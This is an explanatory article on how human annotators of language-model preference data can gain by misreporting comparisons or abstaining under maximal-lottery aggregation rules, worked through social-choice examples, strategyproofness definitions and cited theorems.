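# Strategic misreporting and abstention by annotators under maximal lotteries

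## From annotators' comparisons to a lottery over responses

Developers of language models collect preference data from annotators, who read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Annotators disagree, so developers need a rule that combines their comparisons into a single result. One such rule produces a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average when annotators compare a response drawn from each. The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace maximal lotteries to Kreweras in 1965 and to a more detailed study by Peter Fishburn in 1984.

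AI researchers have since taken up maximal lotteries. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, which trains a model to score well on a reward model fitted to annotators' comparisons. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies them to comparisons between whole models. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer training method, is designed to reach the same distribution as a maximal lottery.

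All of this work starts from the comparisons annotators report. An annotator who cares about the result, perhaps because the prompt touches on politics, may misreport their preferences or abstain.

Suppose five annotators compare three responses, a, b and c, and each has a clear ranking:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a | b | c |
| 3 and 4 | b | c | a |
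| 5 | c | a | b |

If every annotator reports honestly, the maximal lottery selects *a* with probability 3/5 and *b* and *c* with probability 1/5 each. The fourth annotator likes *a* least, so this is a poor result for her. What could she gain by reporting a false ranking?

### Margins, winners and cycles

The majority margin of one response over another is the number of annotators who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. In an example with five annotators, three prefer a to b, so a beats b by 1. Four prefer b to c, so b beats c by 3, and three prefer c to a, so c beats a by 1. When an annotator reverses one comparison, that margin changes by 2, because one response loses a supporter and the other gains one. When an annotator drops out, every margin changes by 1.

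A Condorcet winner is a response with a positive margin over every other response. The example has no Condorcet winner because its majorities form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, even though every individual ranking is consistent. If the fifth annotator agreed with the first two, a would beat both rivals by 1 and be the Condorcet winner.

A maximal lottery depends only on the margins. The theory usually assumes that every annotator ranks all the responses, but the rule still works when annotators compare only some pairs or when their comparisons are inconsistent.

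### The maximal lottery as the solution of a game

Two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the majority margin of her response over her opponent's, and the opponent's payoff is the negative of that margin. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should name it. In a cycle, an opponent who expects a will name c, which beats it. Any fixed choice can be exploited this way, so the players do better to randomize.

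If the first player draws from a lottery p and the second from a lottery q, the expected margin is the sum of p(x) · q(y) · m(x, y) over all pairs of responses, where m(x, y) is the margin of x over y. A lottery p is maximal if this sum is at least zero for every q, which makes p an optimal mixed strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists, and linear programming finds one quickly. There is exactly one when the number of annotators is odd and nobody reports a tie.

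With three responses in a cycle, a short calculation gives the lottery directly. Let a beat b by α, b beat c by β, and c beat a by γ, with all three margins positive. It is enough to check p against an opponent who always names the same response, because any other opponent's result is an average of these cases. The conditions are:

- against a: γ·p(c) − α·p(b) ≥ 0
- against b: α·p(a) − β·p(c) ≥ 0
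- against c: β·p(b) − γ·p(a) ≥ 0

Multiply the first line by β, the second by γ and the third by α, then add them up. Every term cancels and the total is zero. Three numbers that are each at least zero can only add up to zero if all of them are zero, so the inequalities are in fact equations. Their only solution is

p(a) = β/(α+β+γ), p(b) = γ/(α+β+γ), p(c) = α/(α+β+γ).

In the example, α = 1, β = 3 and γ = 1, so the probabilities are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Brandt (2017) confirms this lottery in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of randomized voting rules, by multiplying it with the matrix of margins and getting zero against every response.

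Each response's probability in the formula depends on the margin between the *other two*, so a response that wins by more does not get a larger share. A forum post, *Rock-Paper-Scissors Can Be Weird*, describes a game in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and then changes C so that it always beats A. The margins, as shares of games, go from 0.2 each to 0.2, 0.2 and 1. The best strategy given by the formula goes from one third each to 1/7 for A, 5/7 for B and 1/7 for C. The improvement to C mostly benefits B, because only A beats B, and playing A is now riskier because it always loses to C.

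This lets the fourth annotator gain by misreporting. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, show what happens if she reports c, a, b instead of her true ranking b, c, a. She reverses both comparisons involving b, her real favorite, and so places it last. The margin of b over c falls from 3 to 1, the margin of a over b rises from 1 to 3, and the margin of c over a stays at 1. The new lottery is 1/5 for a, 1/5 for b and 3/5 for c. Her least favorite response, a, has lost a probability of 2/5 to her second choice, c, while b still has 1/5.

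### Size of majorities or direction only

A second version of the rule ignores the size of each majority by replacing every positive margin with 1 and every negative margin with −1 before solving the game. In the example, all three margins become 1, and each response gets probability 1/3. Fishburn's original definition allowed a range of functions to rescale the margins, which covered both versions and many others. If one cubes the margins, for instance, a gets probability 27/29. "Maximal lottery" without a qualifier now usually refers to the version that uses the margins as they are, but in several older papers it refers to the version that ignores their size.

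The choice of version affects an annotator's incentive to lie. Under the direction-only version, the fourth annotator's lie doesn't change the lottery, because a still beats b, b still beats c and c still beats a. She would have to reverse a majority to change it. Under the margin-size version, a report can shift a good deal of probability without reversing any majority, as hers does.

The direction-only version is not necessarily the better rule. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, prove that the margin-size version is the only member of Fishburn's family that never chooses a lottery when another would make some annotators better off and none worse off. They also find that it is among the most manipulable members of the family. For some sets of rankings, no response has positive probability under both versions.

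### When one lottery is better than another

An annotator's ranking is enough to tell whether a lie helped her if the rule returns a single response for certain, but it may not be enough if the rule returns a lottery. Suppose that honesty would bring the fourth annotator c, her second choice, for certain, while a lie would bring b, which she prefers to c, with probability 2/3 and a, which she likes less than c, with probability 1/3. The lottery is worse for her than c if she likes c almost as much as b, and better if she finds c almost as bad as a, but her ranking doesn't show how close c is to either.

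Brandt points out in his survey that people often do not know how they feel about lotteries, and that the numbers they give when asked are likely to be arbitrary. Instead of asking, theorists use tests that compare lotteries from the ranking alone. Three of these tests matter most for maximal lotteries.

The most cautious is the sure-thing comparison (ST), introduced in *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013). Under ST, an annotator prefers lottery p to lottery q if every response that both lotteries can return has the same probability in each, and if the annotator ranks the responses that only p can return above all the shared ones, and the shared ones above those that only q can return. For example, the fourth annotator prefers an even chance of b or c to an even chance of c or a, because c has the same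 probability in both lotteries and this annotator ranks b above c and c above a.

Stochastic dominance (SD) is the standard test in economics. Lottery p is at least as good as q if, for every response x, p is at least as likely as q to return something that the annotator likes at least as much as x. Equivalently, p has at least as high an expected utility as q for *every* utility function that fits the annotator's ranking. By this test, the fourth annotator gains by lying. If her utility is 1 for b, 0 for a, and some value u in between for c, then her expected utility is (1 + u)/5 when she is honest and (1 + 3u)/5 when she lies. The second is larger for any u above zero, so she can tell that lying helps her without knowing how much she likes c.

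The pairwise-comparison preference (PC) uses a simpler test. It favors the lottery that is more likely to return the better response when one response is drawn from each. Formally, p is at least as good as q if the sum of p(x) · q(y), over all pairs in which the annotator prefers x to y, is at least as large as the same sum with p and q swapped. Under PC, the fourth annotator should choose the gamble on b over the certainty of c, since the gamble turns out better with probability 2/3 and worse with probability 1/3. SD does not rank these two options. If u is 0.9, c is better for her, because the gamble's expected utility is only about 0.67.

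The three tests treat these examples as follows, for an annotator who ranks b first, c second and a third:

| Proposed improvement | Compared with | ST | SD | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 b, 1/2 c | 1/2 c, 1/2 a | better | better | better |
| 1/5 b, 3/5 c, 1/5 a | 1/5 b, 1/5 c, 3/5 a | no verdict | better | better |
| 2/3 b, 1/3 a | c for certain | no verdict | no verdict | better |

The pattern holds in general. An improvement under ST is always one under SD, because it moves probability from the bottom of the ranking to the top and leaves the middle unchanged. An improvement under SD is always one under PC. If we draw two responses independently from q, each is equally likely to be the better one. If we instead draw the first from p, where p dominates q, then whatever the second response is, the first is at least as likely as before to rank above it and no more likely to rank below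 it.

PC can conveniently compare any two lotteries, but it counts how often an annotator would be better off and ignores by how much. Its preferences can also be cyclic. Brandt (2026), in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*, gives an example with four responses, ranked a, b, c, d from best to worst. Under PC, c for certain is better than a 2/5 chance of a and a 3/5 chance of d. That lottery is better, by 40% to 36%, than a 3/5 chance of b and a 2/5 chance of d, which in turn is better than c for certain. These preferences are incompatible with expected utility, though Brandt notes that real people often violate its axioms too.

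Under PC, a majority of annotators can object to a maximal lottery. In the opening example, three of the five annotators would rather have c for certain than the honest lottery of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. For the third and fourth annotators, c is better than the draw with probability 3/5 and worse with probability 1/5, and for the fifth c is the favorite. The lottery is still maximal because the first two annotators prefer it strongly enough to balance the other three. For each of them, the draw is better than c with probability 4/5 and never worse, so the comparison averaged over all five annotators is exactly even. When there is no Condorcet winner, for every lottery there is some majority that can object to it.

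### Strategyproofness and participation

A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can get a preferred outcome by misreporting. Since many pairs of lotteries are incomparable under ST and SD, this definition has two versions. A rule is *weakly* strategyproof if no lie ever gives the annotator a lottery that she strictly prefers. It is *strongly* strategyproof if honesty always gives her a lottery at least as good as any she could get by lying. The two versions differ when the lottery she gets by lying is incomparable to the one she gets by being honest. For example, a lie that replaces c for certain with the gamble on b and a does not violate weak SD-strategyproofness, but it does violate the strong kind, because some annotators with this ranking would gain from it. Under PC all lotteries are comparable, so weak and strong mean the same thing.

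When a test allows more pairs of lotteries to be compared, more lies count as gains, so the test is harder for a rule to pass. Strong SD-strategyproofness, the most demanding of these properties, implies PC-strategyproofness, which implies weak SD-strategyproofness, which implies weak ST-strategyproofness.

Papers define "SD-strategyproofness" differently, so readers need to check which definition applies. Without a qualifier, the term means the weak property in Brandt's 2017 survey and in Aziz, Brandt and Brill, but the strong one in the 2022 paper by Brandt and colleagues. Gibbard, whose 1977 theorem on randomized voting rules is the starting point for much of this literature, also used the strong property. Results from two papers can therefore appear to contradict each other when they concern different properties.

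Participation is the corresponding property for abstention. *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) defines three degrees of it using SD. Under weak participation, no annotator can get a strictly preferred lottery by abstaining. Under strong participation, taking part always gives her a lottery at least as good as abstaining would. Very strong participation requires that taking part make her strictly better off, unless abstaining would already give her the best possible result. Under PC, weak and strong participation again coincide. A rule can satisfy either participation or strategyproofness without the other.

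Unlike lying, abstention can change the number of annotators from odd to even, and the maximal lottery may then no longer be unique. If the fourth annotator abstains, a beats b by 2, b beats c by 2, and a and c tie. Every lottery that gives a at least half of the probability and c the rest is then maximal, so what she gains or loses by abstaining depends on which one the developers pick.

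## A single annotator when majority preferences form a cycle

The fourth annotator in the opening example gained by ranking her favorite response last. Aziz and colleagues give a case in which the liar keeps her favorite in first place. Five annotators again compare three responses:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | b |
| 2 | a | b | c |
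| 3 and 4 | b | c | a |
| 5 | c | a | b |

Three of the five annotators prefer a to b, three prefer b to c, and three prefer c to a. The majorities form a cycle in which every margin is 1, so the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first annotator reports a, b, c, swapping only her second and third choices. The margin of b over c rises from 1 to 3, and the lottery becomes 3/5 for a and 1/5 each for b and c. The probability of getting her favorite rises from 1/3 to 3/5, and the probability of getting one of her top two rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so she is better off under SD. If her utility is 1 for a, u for c and 0 for b, her expected utility rises from (1 + u)/3 to (3 + u)/5, a gain of (4 − 2u)/15, which is more than 2/15 even if she likes c almost as much as a.

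### Weakening the response that beats a favorite

The first annotator's lie doesn't involve a, but it helps a because it makes c, the only response that beats a, lose more heavily to b. In the game that defines the maximal lottery, an opponent who always names b loses to a by 1 and beats c by 3. The lottery has to break even against this opponent, so it must return a three times as often as c. Before the lie, both margins were 1, so a and c were equally likely.

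In this kind of lie, which voting theorists call burying, the annotator ranks a strong rival below a response she likes less. To gain from it here, she needs to know which way the cycle runs, but not the margins. In any three-response cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, an annotator whose true ranking is a, c, b gains by swapping her last two choices. If the cycle ran the other way, with a beating c, c beating b and b beating a, each by 3, the same swap would cut the probability of a from 1/3 to 1/7.

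After the lie, the five reported rankings are exactly those of the opening example. A developer who sees them can't tell whether the first annotator is honest. The fourth annotator, who ranks b first, c second and a third, now has a reason to lie too. These are the lotteries she can produce if the others leave their reports as they are:

| Her report | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a (honest) | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
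| c, b, a | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| c, a, b | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| any ranking with a above c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of a, the annotator's last choice, increases with the margin of b over c, so she makes a more likely by honestly ranking b, her favorite, above c, her second choice. If she swaps b and c in her report, the lottery becomes uniform again, and she prefers this to the honest outcome under stochastic dominance (SD).

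Brandt and colleagues use the more drastic lie in the third row, where she ranks her favorite, b, last and makes her second choice, c, more likely to win. The two lies are incomparable under SD and tied under PC. With utilities of 1 for b, u for c and 0 for a, her expected utility is (1 + u)/3 from the milder lie and (1 + 3u)/5 from the drastic one. The drastic lie is better for her only if u is above 1/2, meaning that c is closer in value to b than to a.

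The same kind of cycle appears in research on training language models. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers three types of annotator, who rank the responses A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B. The types make up shares s₁, s₂ and s₃ of the population, each below one half. The Nash equilibrium, which here is the maximal lottery, selects A with probability 1 − 2s₃, B with probability 1 − 2s₁ and C with probability 1 − 2s₂.

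Each type therefore lowers the probability of its second choice. For example, the first type ranks B second, and the probability of B falls as s₁ grows. Pásztor and colleagues take the preferences as given and do not study lying, but the effect of a lie follows from their formula. If an annotator of the second type reports C, A, B, she stops lowering the probability of C, her second choice, and starts lowering that of A, her last. In a population of n annotators, this moves a probability of 2/n from A to C. The fourth annotator's drastic lie is an example with five annotators and shares of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, so it moves 2/5.

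### How much one lie changes the lottery

Let S be the sum of the three margins in the cycle, and β the margin of b over c. An annotator who ranks a, c, b and buries c raises β by 2, and therefore S by 2 as well. The probability of a goes from β/S to (β + 2)/(S + 2), an increase of

(β + 2)/(S + 2) − β/S = 2(S − β) / (S(S + 2)).

If every margin is 1, then S is 3 and the increase is 4/15, or about 27 percentage points. If every margin is 100, then S is 300 and the increase is 400/90,600, or about 0.44 percentage points.

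The new lottery multiplies the probabilities of b and c by S/(S + 2) and adds what they lose to the probability of a. This is the same as drawing from the honest lottery with probability S/(S + 2) and letting the liar choose the response herself with probability 2/(S + 2). She gets to choose two times in five in the first example, and about once in 150 when the margins are 100.

The fourth annotator's milder lie, swapping her top two choices, can be described similarly. Her honest lottery is a mixture that returns her last choice with probability 2/S and otherwise draws from the lottery she gets by lying. The swap removes the first part of this mixture. It works only if the majority for her first choice over her second is larger than 2, because otherwise the swap breaks the cycle.

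The effect depends on the margins and not directly on the number of annotators. If a million and one annotators split almost evenly on every pair, so that each margin is 1, a single liar has as much influence as in a group of five. If the majority percentages stay the same as the group grows, the margins grow too, and one person's influence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

These calculations assume that every annotator judges every pair, which is rarely true of preference data for language models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* defines each margin as the difference between wins and losses divided by the number of comparisons of that pair, so one false comparison matters most when the pair has few others. Suppose three models form a cycle with 60% majorities, so that every margin is 0.2. If annotators compared b and c only ten times, changing one comparison turns 6–4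 into 7–3, which raises the margin to 0.4 and the probability of a from 1/3 to 1/2. With a thousand comparisons of b and c, the probability of a would rise only to about 0.336.

The formula also stops applying when a majority reverses, and the lottery can then change abruptly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives an example with two language groups and three models. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3. Model 1 also beats model 3 among English speakers but loses to it among Spanish speakers. All the margins are 0.6. When English speakers have a weight of 49%, models 1 and 3 each get a probability of about 0.495. At 51%, model 1 gets a probability of 1.

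With three responses and an odd number of annotators, an annotator can't profit from turning a cycle into a win for one response, even in a close vote. Suppose x beats y by 1, y beats z, and z beats x. She can reverse the majority for x over y only if she honestly prefers x to y, and her lie then makes y the certain result. At best y is her second choice, so she gives up some chance of x, which she prefers to y, to avoid z, which she likes less than y. The probability of z was 1/S, because it depends on the margin of x over y, and the probability of x was at least as large. Under PC, she is therefore at best indifferent to the change. If she reverses two majorities at once, she gets her last choice for certain.

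### When someone can always gain

Brandl and colleagues prove that, under the margin-size version, at least one annotator can gain under SD by lying if there is no weak Condorcet winner and every possible ranking of the responses occurs at least once among the annotators. A weak Condorcet winner is a response that no other response beats, although some may tie with it.

The paper omits the proof for lack of space, but for three responses, burying is enough to prove the result. If each of the three responses loses to another, the majorities must form a cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If every ranking occurs, some annotator ranks the responses a, c, b, and that annotator gains by burying c below b.

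Without some variety of opinion, a cycle doesn't guarantee that an annotator can gain by misreporting. Suppose there are three annotators, with the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b. Every majority margin is 1 and the maximal lottery is uniform, but no annotator can get a better lottery under SD or PC by giving a false ranking. Any false ranking from the first annotator makes either b or c certain. Under PC, she finds b exactly as good as the uniform lottery. She would prefer b if she values it more than the average of a and c, but her ranking doesn't show whether she does.

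With more responses, the theorem's condition becomes very hard to meet. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible rankings without ties. The theorem allows annotators to be indifferent and requires the rankings with ties to occur as well:

| Responses | Rankings without ties | Rankings with ties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 5 | 120 | 541 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 102,247,563 |

A developer comparing ten responses would need more than 100 million annotators for the theorem to apply. But its condition is sufficient, not necessary, and an annotator can still gain in both five-annotator examples, which fall far short of it. Brandt and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as open to manipulation under PC in most cases without a weak Condorcet winner. Simulations give a better idea than the theorem of how often this happens.

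### Cycles among more than three responses

The principle behind burying carries over to larger cycles. Geiger, Knebel and Frey (2018), in *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation*, study the same games as models of competing species. They give a formula for the equilibrium probabilities when the number of options is odd and the equilibrium is unique and includes all of them. Each option has a weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight. An option's weight is a sum over all the ways to divide the other options into pairs, where each way contributes the product of the margins within its pairs, with the appropriate sign. With three options there is only one pair, so the weight is the margin between the other two. With five there are three possible pairings. An option's own comparisons never enter its weight, and affect its probability only by changing the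 weights of the others.

In larger cycles, a lie can also reduce a response's probability to zero without reversing any majority preference, which is impossible with three responses. As Geiger and colleagues show, all three options in a rock-paper-scissors cycle keep a positive probability however unequal the payoffs are. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where each of five options beats two others, changing the size of the payoffs can eliminate options even if no result changes direction.

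One annotator can sometimes do this alone. Suppose seven annotators have these rankings:

- a, b, c, e, d
- b, c, d, a, e
- c, d, e, b, a
- d, e, a, c, b
- e, a, b, d, c
- a, b, c, d, e
- e, d, c, b, a

Each response beats two others by a margin of 1 and loses to the other two by 1, so the maximal lottery gives each a probability of 1/5. Suppose the last annotator reports e, d, b, c, a instead of her true ranking e, d, c, b, a. The margin of b over c rises from 1 to 3, and the new lottery gives b, d and e a probability of 1/3 each and a and c a probability of 0. She is better off under stochastic dominance (SD). For example, the combined probability of her two favorites, e and d, rises from 2/5 to 2/3, and the probability of her last choice, a, falls from 1/5 to 0.

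This depends on the margins being so small. If each were 100, the same lie would shift the probabilities slightly and eliminate nothing.

### What the direction-only version prevents and what it costs

None of the profitable lies so far would change the lottery under the direction-only version, because none of them reverses a majority. When there are no ties, an annotator can affect the lottery only if her honest comparison supports a majority with a margin of exactly 1. Brandl and colleagues point out that margins this small are unlikely in a large group, so a single person usually can't change the lottery.

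With three responses and no majority ties, she can't gain even if she finds such a majority. The direction-only version then selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives each response probability 1/3. Brandt and colleagues prove that this rule is PC-strategyproof and credit the idea to Potthoff (1970).

This protection fails once there are four responses. Brandl and colleagues show that under every version in Fishburn's family, an annotator can gain, in the SD sense, by misreporting. In their example, three annotators rank the responses a, d, c, b; c, b, a, d; and b, d, a, c. Majorities prefer a to c, c to b and b to a, which forms a cycle, and d loses to both a and b. Every margin is 1, so all versions give the same lottery, with probability 1/3 each on a, b and c. If the third annotator swaps her last two choices and reports b, d, c, a, the majority between a and c reverses,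 and the lottery becomes 1/3 each on b, c and d. Her misreport moves probability 1/3 from a, her third choice, to d, her second.

An annotator who is indifferent between two responses can gain by misreporting even when there are only three responses. In another of their examples, one annotator ranks the responses a, b, c, another ranks them c, a, b, and a third puts b first and is indifferent between a and c. If the third annotator reports honestly, b gets no probability. If she pretends to prefer c to a, she creates a majority cycle and b gets probability 1/3.

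In exchange for its resistance, the direction-only version ignores how strong the majorities are. Brandl and colleagues give an example with 100 annotators, of whom 49 rank c, a, b, 48 rank a, b, c, and 3 rank b, c, a. The majorities form a cycle, so the direction-only version gives b a probability of 1/3, although 97 annotators prefer a to b. The margins are 94 for a over b, 2 for b over c, and 4 for c over a, so the margin-size version gives a 0.02, b 0.04, and c 0.94. The near-unanimous preference for a over b therefore lowers b's probability, but c gains from this rather than a.

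The direction-only version can also choose a lottery that every annotator would agree to replace. Brandl and colleagues construct a case with five annotators and nine responses, a to i, in which the majorities are so symmetrical that each response gets 1/9. Every annotator ranks d, e and f each directly above a different one of g, h and i, so moving all the probability of g, h and i to d, e and f would make all five annotators better off under SD. The problem affects any rule that uses only the direction of majorities and treats all responses alike. It may matter little in practice, since Brandl and colleagues found no such failure of the direction-only version in their simulations.

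A developer could also choose a version between the two by rescaling the margins with a function that grows more slowly than they do, such as the square root. The lie in Aziz and colleagues' example would then raise a's probability to only about 0.46 instead of 3/5, so the incentive to lie is weaker but remains. Brandl and colleagues note that their theorem on profitable lies extends to every version in which a larger majority always counts for more.

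## A single annotator when one response beats all others

When one response beats every other in the annotators' honest comparisons, every version of the maximal lottery selects it with certainty, and no single annotator can get an outcome she prefers under PC by lying. None of the earlier examples of profitable lies had such a response. Rémi Peyre sketched the argument for the direction-only version in a popular article in 2012, and *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System* (Hoang, 2017) gives it in full. Brandl and colleagues state the result for every version in Fishburn's family but omit the proof for lack of space.

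### Why the lie fails

The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that picking the Condorcet winner is strategyproof as long as there is one both before and after the lie. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner when an annotator reports honestly, and her lie makes y the Condorcet winner instead. She must have reversed the majority for x over y, which she can do only if she honestly prefers x to y. The lie therefore gives her a response she likes less, whatever her utilities are.

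The harder case is a lie that leaves no Condorcet winner, so that the rule returns a lottery q. For the margin-size version, the proof takes three inequalities. Let h be the probability that q returns something the liar likes better than x, minus the probability that it returns something she likes less. Under PC, she prefers q to x exactly when h is positive. But h is also the amount that her honest comparisons add to the expected margin of q over x, since each comparison counts as 1 or −1. Let r be the amount that her false comparisons add, and o the amount that everyone else's comparisons add. Then:

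- o + h ≤ −(1 − q(x)), because x honestly beats every other response by at least 1, and q returns another response with probability 1 − q(x)
- o + r ≥ 0, because q is maximal for the reported comparisons, so x can't beat it
- r ≤ 1 − q(x), because one annotator adds at most 1 to the margin of any response over x

The last two lines give o ≥ −(1 − q(x)). Putting this into the first line gives h ≤ 0, so she doesn't prefer q.

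At best, she can make h equal to zero. For that, x must beat every other response in q by exactly 1, and she must report all of them above x. If x beats every rival by 3 or more, she can't change the outcome. If the number of annotators is even and nobody reports a tie, the smallest possible winning margin is 2, and she can at most turn a win for x into a tie with a response she likes less.

The same inequalities, with the honest and false reports exchanged, show that an annotator cannot gain from a lie that turns a lottery into a single certain response. Brandt and colleagues combine the two cases to show that, under PC, nobody gains from a lie if either the honest or the false report makes one response certain. This requires that the rule never return a single response with certainty when several lotteries are maximal.

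### Inconsistent and missing comparisons

The proof treats each comparison with x separately, so it does not require the false comparisons to form a ranking. This matters for preference data because annotators who judge one pair at a time can report that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Allowing such cycles gives a liar more options than rankings would, but none of them helps her when there is a Condorcet winner. The result also holds if she judges only some of the pairs, provided she judges each pair at most once and the margins are raw counts.

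It can fail if the developer divides each margin by the number of comparisons of that pair, as *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* does. Suppose x beats a by 55 comparisons to 45, a beats b by 60 to 40, and x beats b by only 3 to 2. An annotator who ranks the responses a, x, b supplied one of the three comparisons that favored x over b. If she reverses it, b beats x by 3 to 2 and the responses form a cycle. The margins are then 0.1 for x over a, 0.2 for a over b and 0.2 for b over x, so the lottery gives 2/5 to a, 2/5 to x and 1/5 to b. She is twice as likely to get a response she ranks above x as one she ranks below it, so she gains under PC.

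With raw counts, the margins after the same lie would be 10, 20 and 1, and the lottery would select a with probability only 1/31 and b with probability 10/31. Developers who prefer shares can keep the protection by collecting the same number of comparisons for every pair.

### Hoang's proof and the uniqueness claim

Hoang's proof for the direction-only version starts from the fact that a liar can reverse only majorities she agrees with. Any response that beats x after she lies must therefore be one she honestly ranks below x, and every response she ranks above x still loses to x. Since x can't beat the new lottery, the lottery returns responses that beat x at least as often as responses that lose to x. So it is at least as likely to give her something worse than x as something better.

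When only one annotator lies, this reasoning also covers all the other versions in Fishburn's family. A majority that one annotator reverses ends up with a margin of exactly 1, and every version gives all other majorities at least as much weight as that one.

Hoang's argument also works if several annotators with the same ranking lie together. Hoang calls a rule Condorcet-proof if, whenever a Condorcet winner exists, the rule selects it and no such group can gain under PC by lying. Leaving majority ties aside, the direction-only maximal lottery is the only Condorcet-proof rule among those that use only the direction of majorities.

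The claim is weaker for rules that also use the size of majorities. They must agree with the direction-only version when there are no majority ties and the margins, as shares of the annotators, add up to less than 1 over all pairs. This requires an average margin below about 33 percentage points with three responses (3 pairs) and below about 2.2 points with ten (45 pairs). Hoang suspects that other Condorcet-proof rules exist but did not find a description of them.

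The proof of uniqueness works backwards from the reports. Suppose a rule returns a different lottery from the direction-only version. Then for some response x, the lottery is more likely to return something that x beats than something that beats x. Hoang constructs a group of annotators who honestly rank everything that x beats above x, and everything that beats x below it. The observed reports could have come from this group lying when x was the honest Condorcet winner. Everyone in the group prefers the lottery to x, so they gain by lying. The limit on the margins ensures that the reports could include enough of these liars.

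Hoang's theorem may seem to contradict the result of Brandl and colleagues, since the margin-size version often disagrees with the direction-only version when margins are small. The difference is that they consider one liar and Hoang considers a group with a shared ranking. An example that Hoang uses against another voting rule, the Schulze method, also shows this difference. Fifteen annotators compare x, y and z:

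| Annotators | Honest ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | x, y, z | x, z, y |
| 3 | y, x, z | y, x, z |
| 3 | y, z, x | y, z, x |
| 2 | z, y, x | z, y, x |

When all annotators report honestly, y is the Condorcet winner. After the seven annotators lie, y beats x by 1, x beats z by 5 and z beats y by 3. The Schulze method drops the weakest majority, y over x, and selects x, the seven's favorite. The margin-size lottery gives x probability 1/3, y 5/9 and z 1/9, which the seven also prefer to y under PC. The direction-only lottery gives each response probability 1/3, which is no better for them than y under PC.

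### Annotators who care mostly about their favorite

When there is a Condorcet winner, a single annotator who compares lotteries by PC cannot gain by misreporting, but one who compares them by expected utility may. Suppose three annotators rank the responses a, x, b; x, a, b; and b, x, a. Two of the three prefer x to a, two prefer x to b, and two prefer a to b, so x is the Condorcet winner. If the first annotator reports a, b, x, then b beats x, x beats a and a beats b, each by one vote, and the lottery becomes uniform.

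Under PC, she is indifferent between x and this lottery. Suppose her utility is 1 for a, u for x and 0 for b. Her expected utility is u if she is honest and (1 + u)/3 if she tells the lie, so the lie helps her if u is below 1/2. If u is 0.1, the lie raises her expected utility from 0.1 to about 0.37, and if u is 0.9, the lie lowers it from 0.9 to about 0.63.

Stochastic dominance (SD) can't rank the outcome of this lie against the outcome of honest reporting, so the lie violates strong SD-strategyproofness but not the weak kind. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, use the same two outcomes, the middle response for certain and the uniform lottery, as an example of lotteries that SD can't compare.

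A different rule wouldn't solve this problem without giving up something else. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) considers rules that are strategyproof for every utility function when the number of annotators is odd. If every response must have a chance of winning, the profiles with a Condorcet winner are essentially the largest set on which such a rule can do anything other than pick an annotator at random and return her favorite.

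How much an annotator can gain also depends on the version of the rule. In a cycle, the direction-only version usually gives a single liar less influence, but it can give her more when there is a narrow Condorcet winner. Suppose 101 annotators compare the three responses. One ranks them a, x, b, fifty rank them x, a, b, and fifty rank them b, x, a. Then x beats a by 99 and b by 1, and a beats b by 1. If the lone annotator reports a, b, x, the two versions return very different lotteries:

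| Version | a | x | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Margin size | 1/101 | 1/101 | 99/101 |

Under the direction-only version, the lie benefits her if u is below 1/2, and it gives a 1/3 chance to a response that everyone else ranks below x. Under the margin-size version, the same lie makes her last choice almost certain. In general, if x beats her favorite by α, the lie then benefits her only if u is below a threshold of 1/(1 + α), which is 1/100 in this example.

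### Which strengths of preference are safe

Suppose an annotator's last choice is worth 0 to her. With three responses, she has no reason to lie if the Condorcet winner is worth at least half as much to her as her favorite. With more responses, the value of the response she ranks just below the winner matters too. Lying can't raise her expected utility if the difference in value between her favorite and the winner is no larger than the difference between the winner and that next response. This is because any lottery she can reach by lying is at least as likely to return something worse than the winner as something better, and each loss is at least as large as any gain.

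An annotator who values the winner highly may still gain by lying if she values the response just below it in her ranking nearly as much. We can show this by adding a response c, which everyone ranks last, to the three-annotator example. If the first annotator values a at 1, x at 0.9, b at 0.85 and c at 0, the same lie raises her expected utility from 0.9 to about 0.917.

Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studies which utilities make honesty optimal in every situation, including cycles. With three responses and no majority ties, the direction-only version is the only rule that selects every Condorcet winner and is safe for annotators who value their second choice exactly halfway between the other two. For any other spacing, no rule that selects every Condorcet winner is safe.

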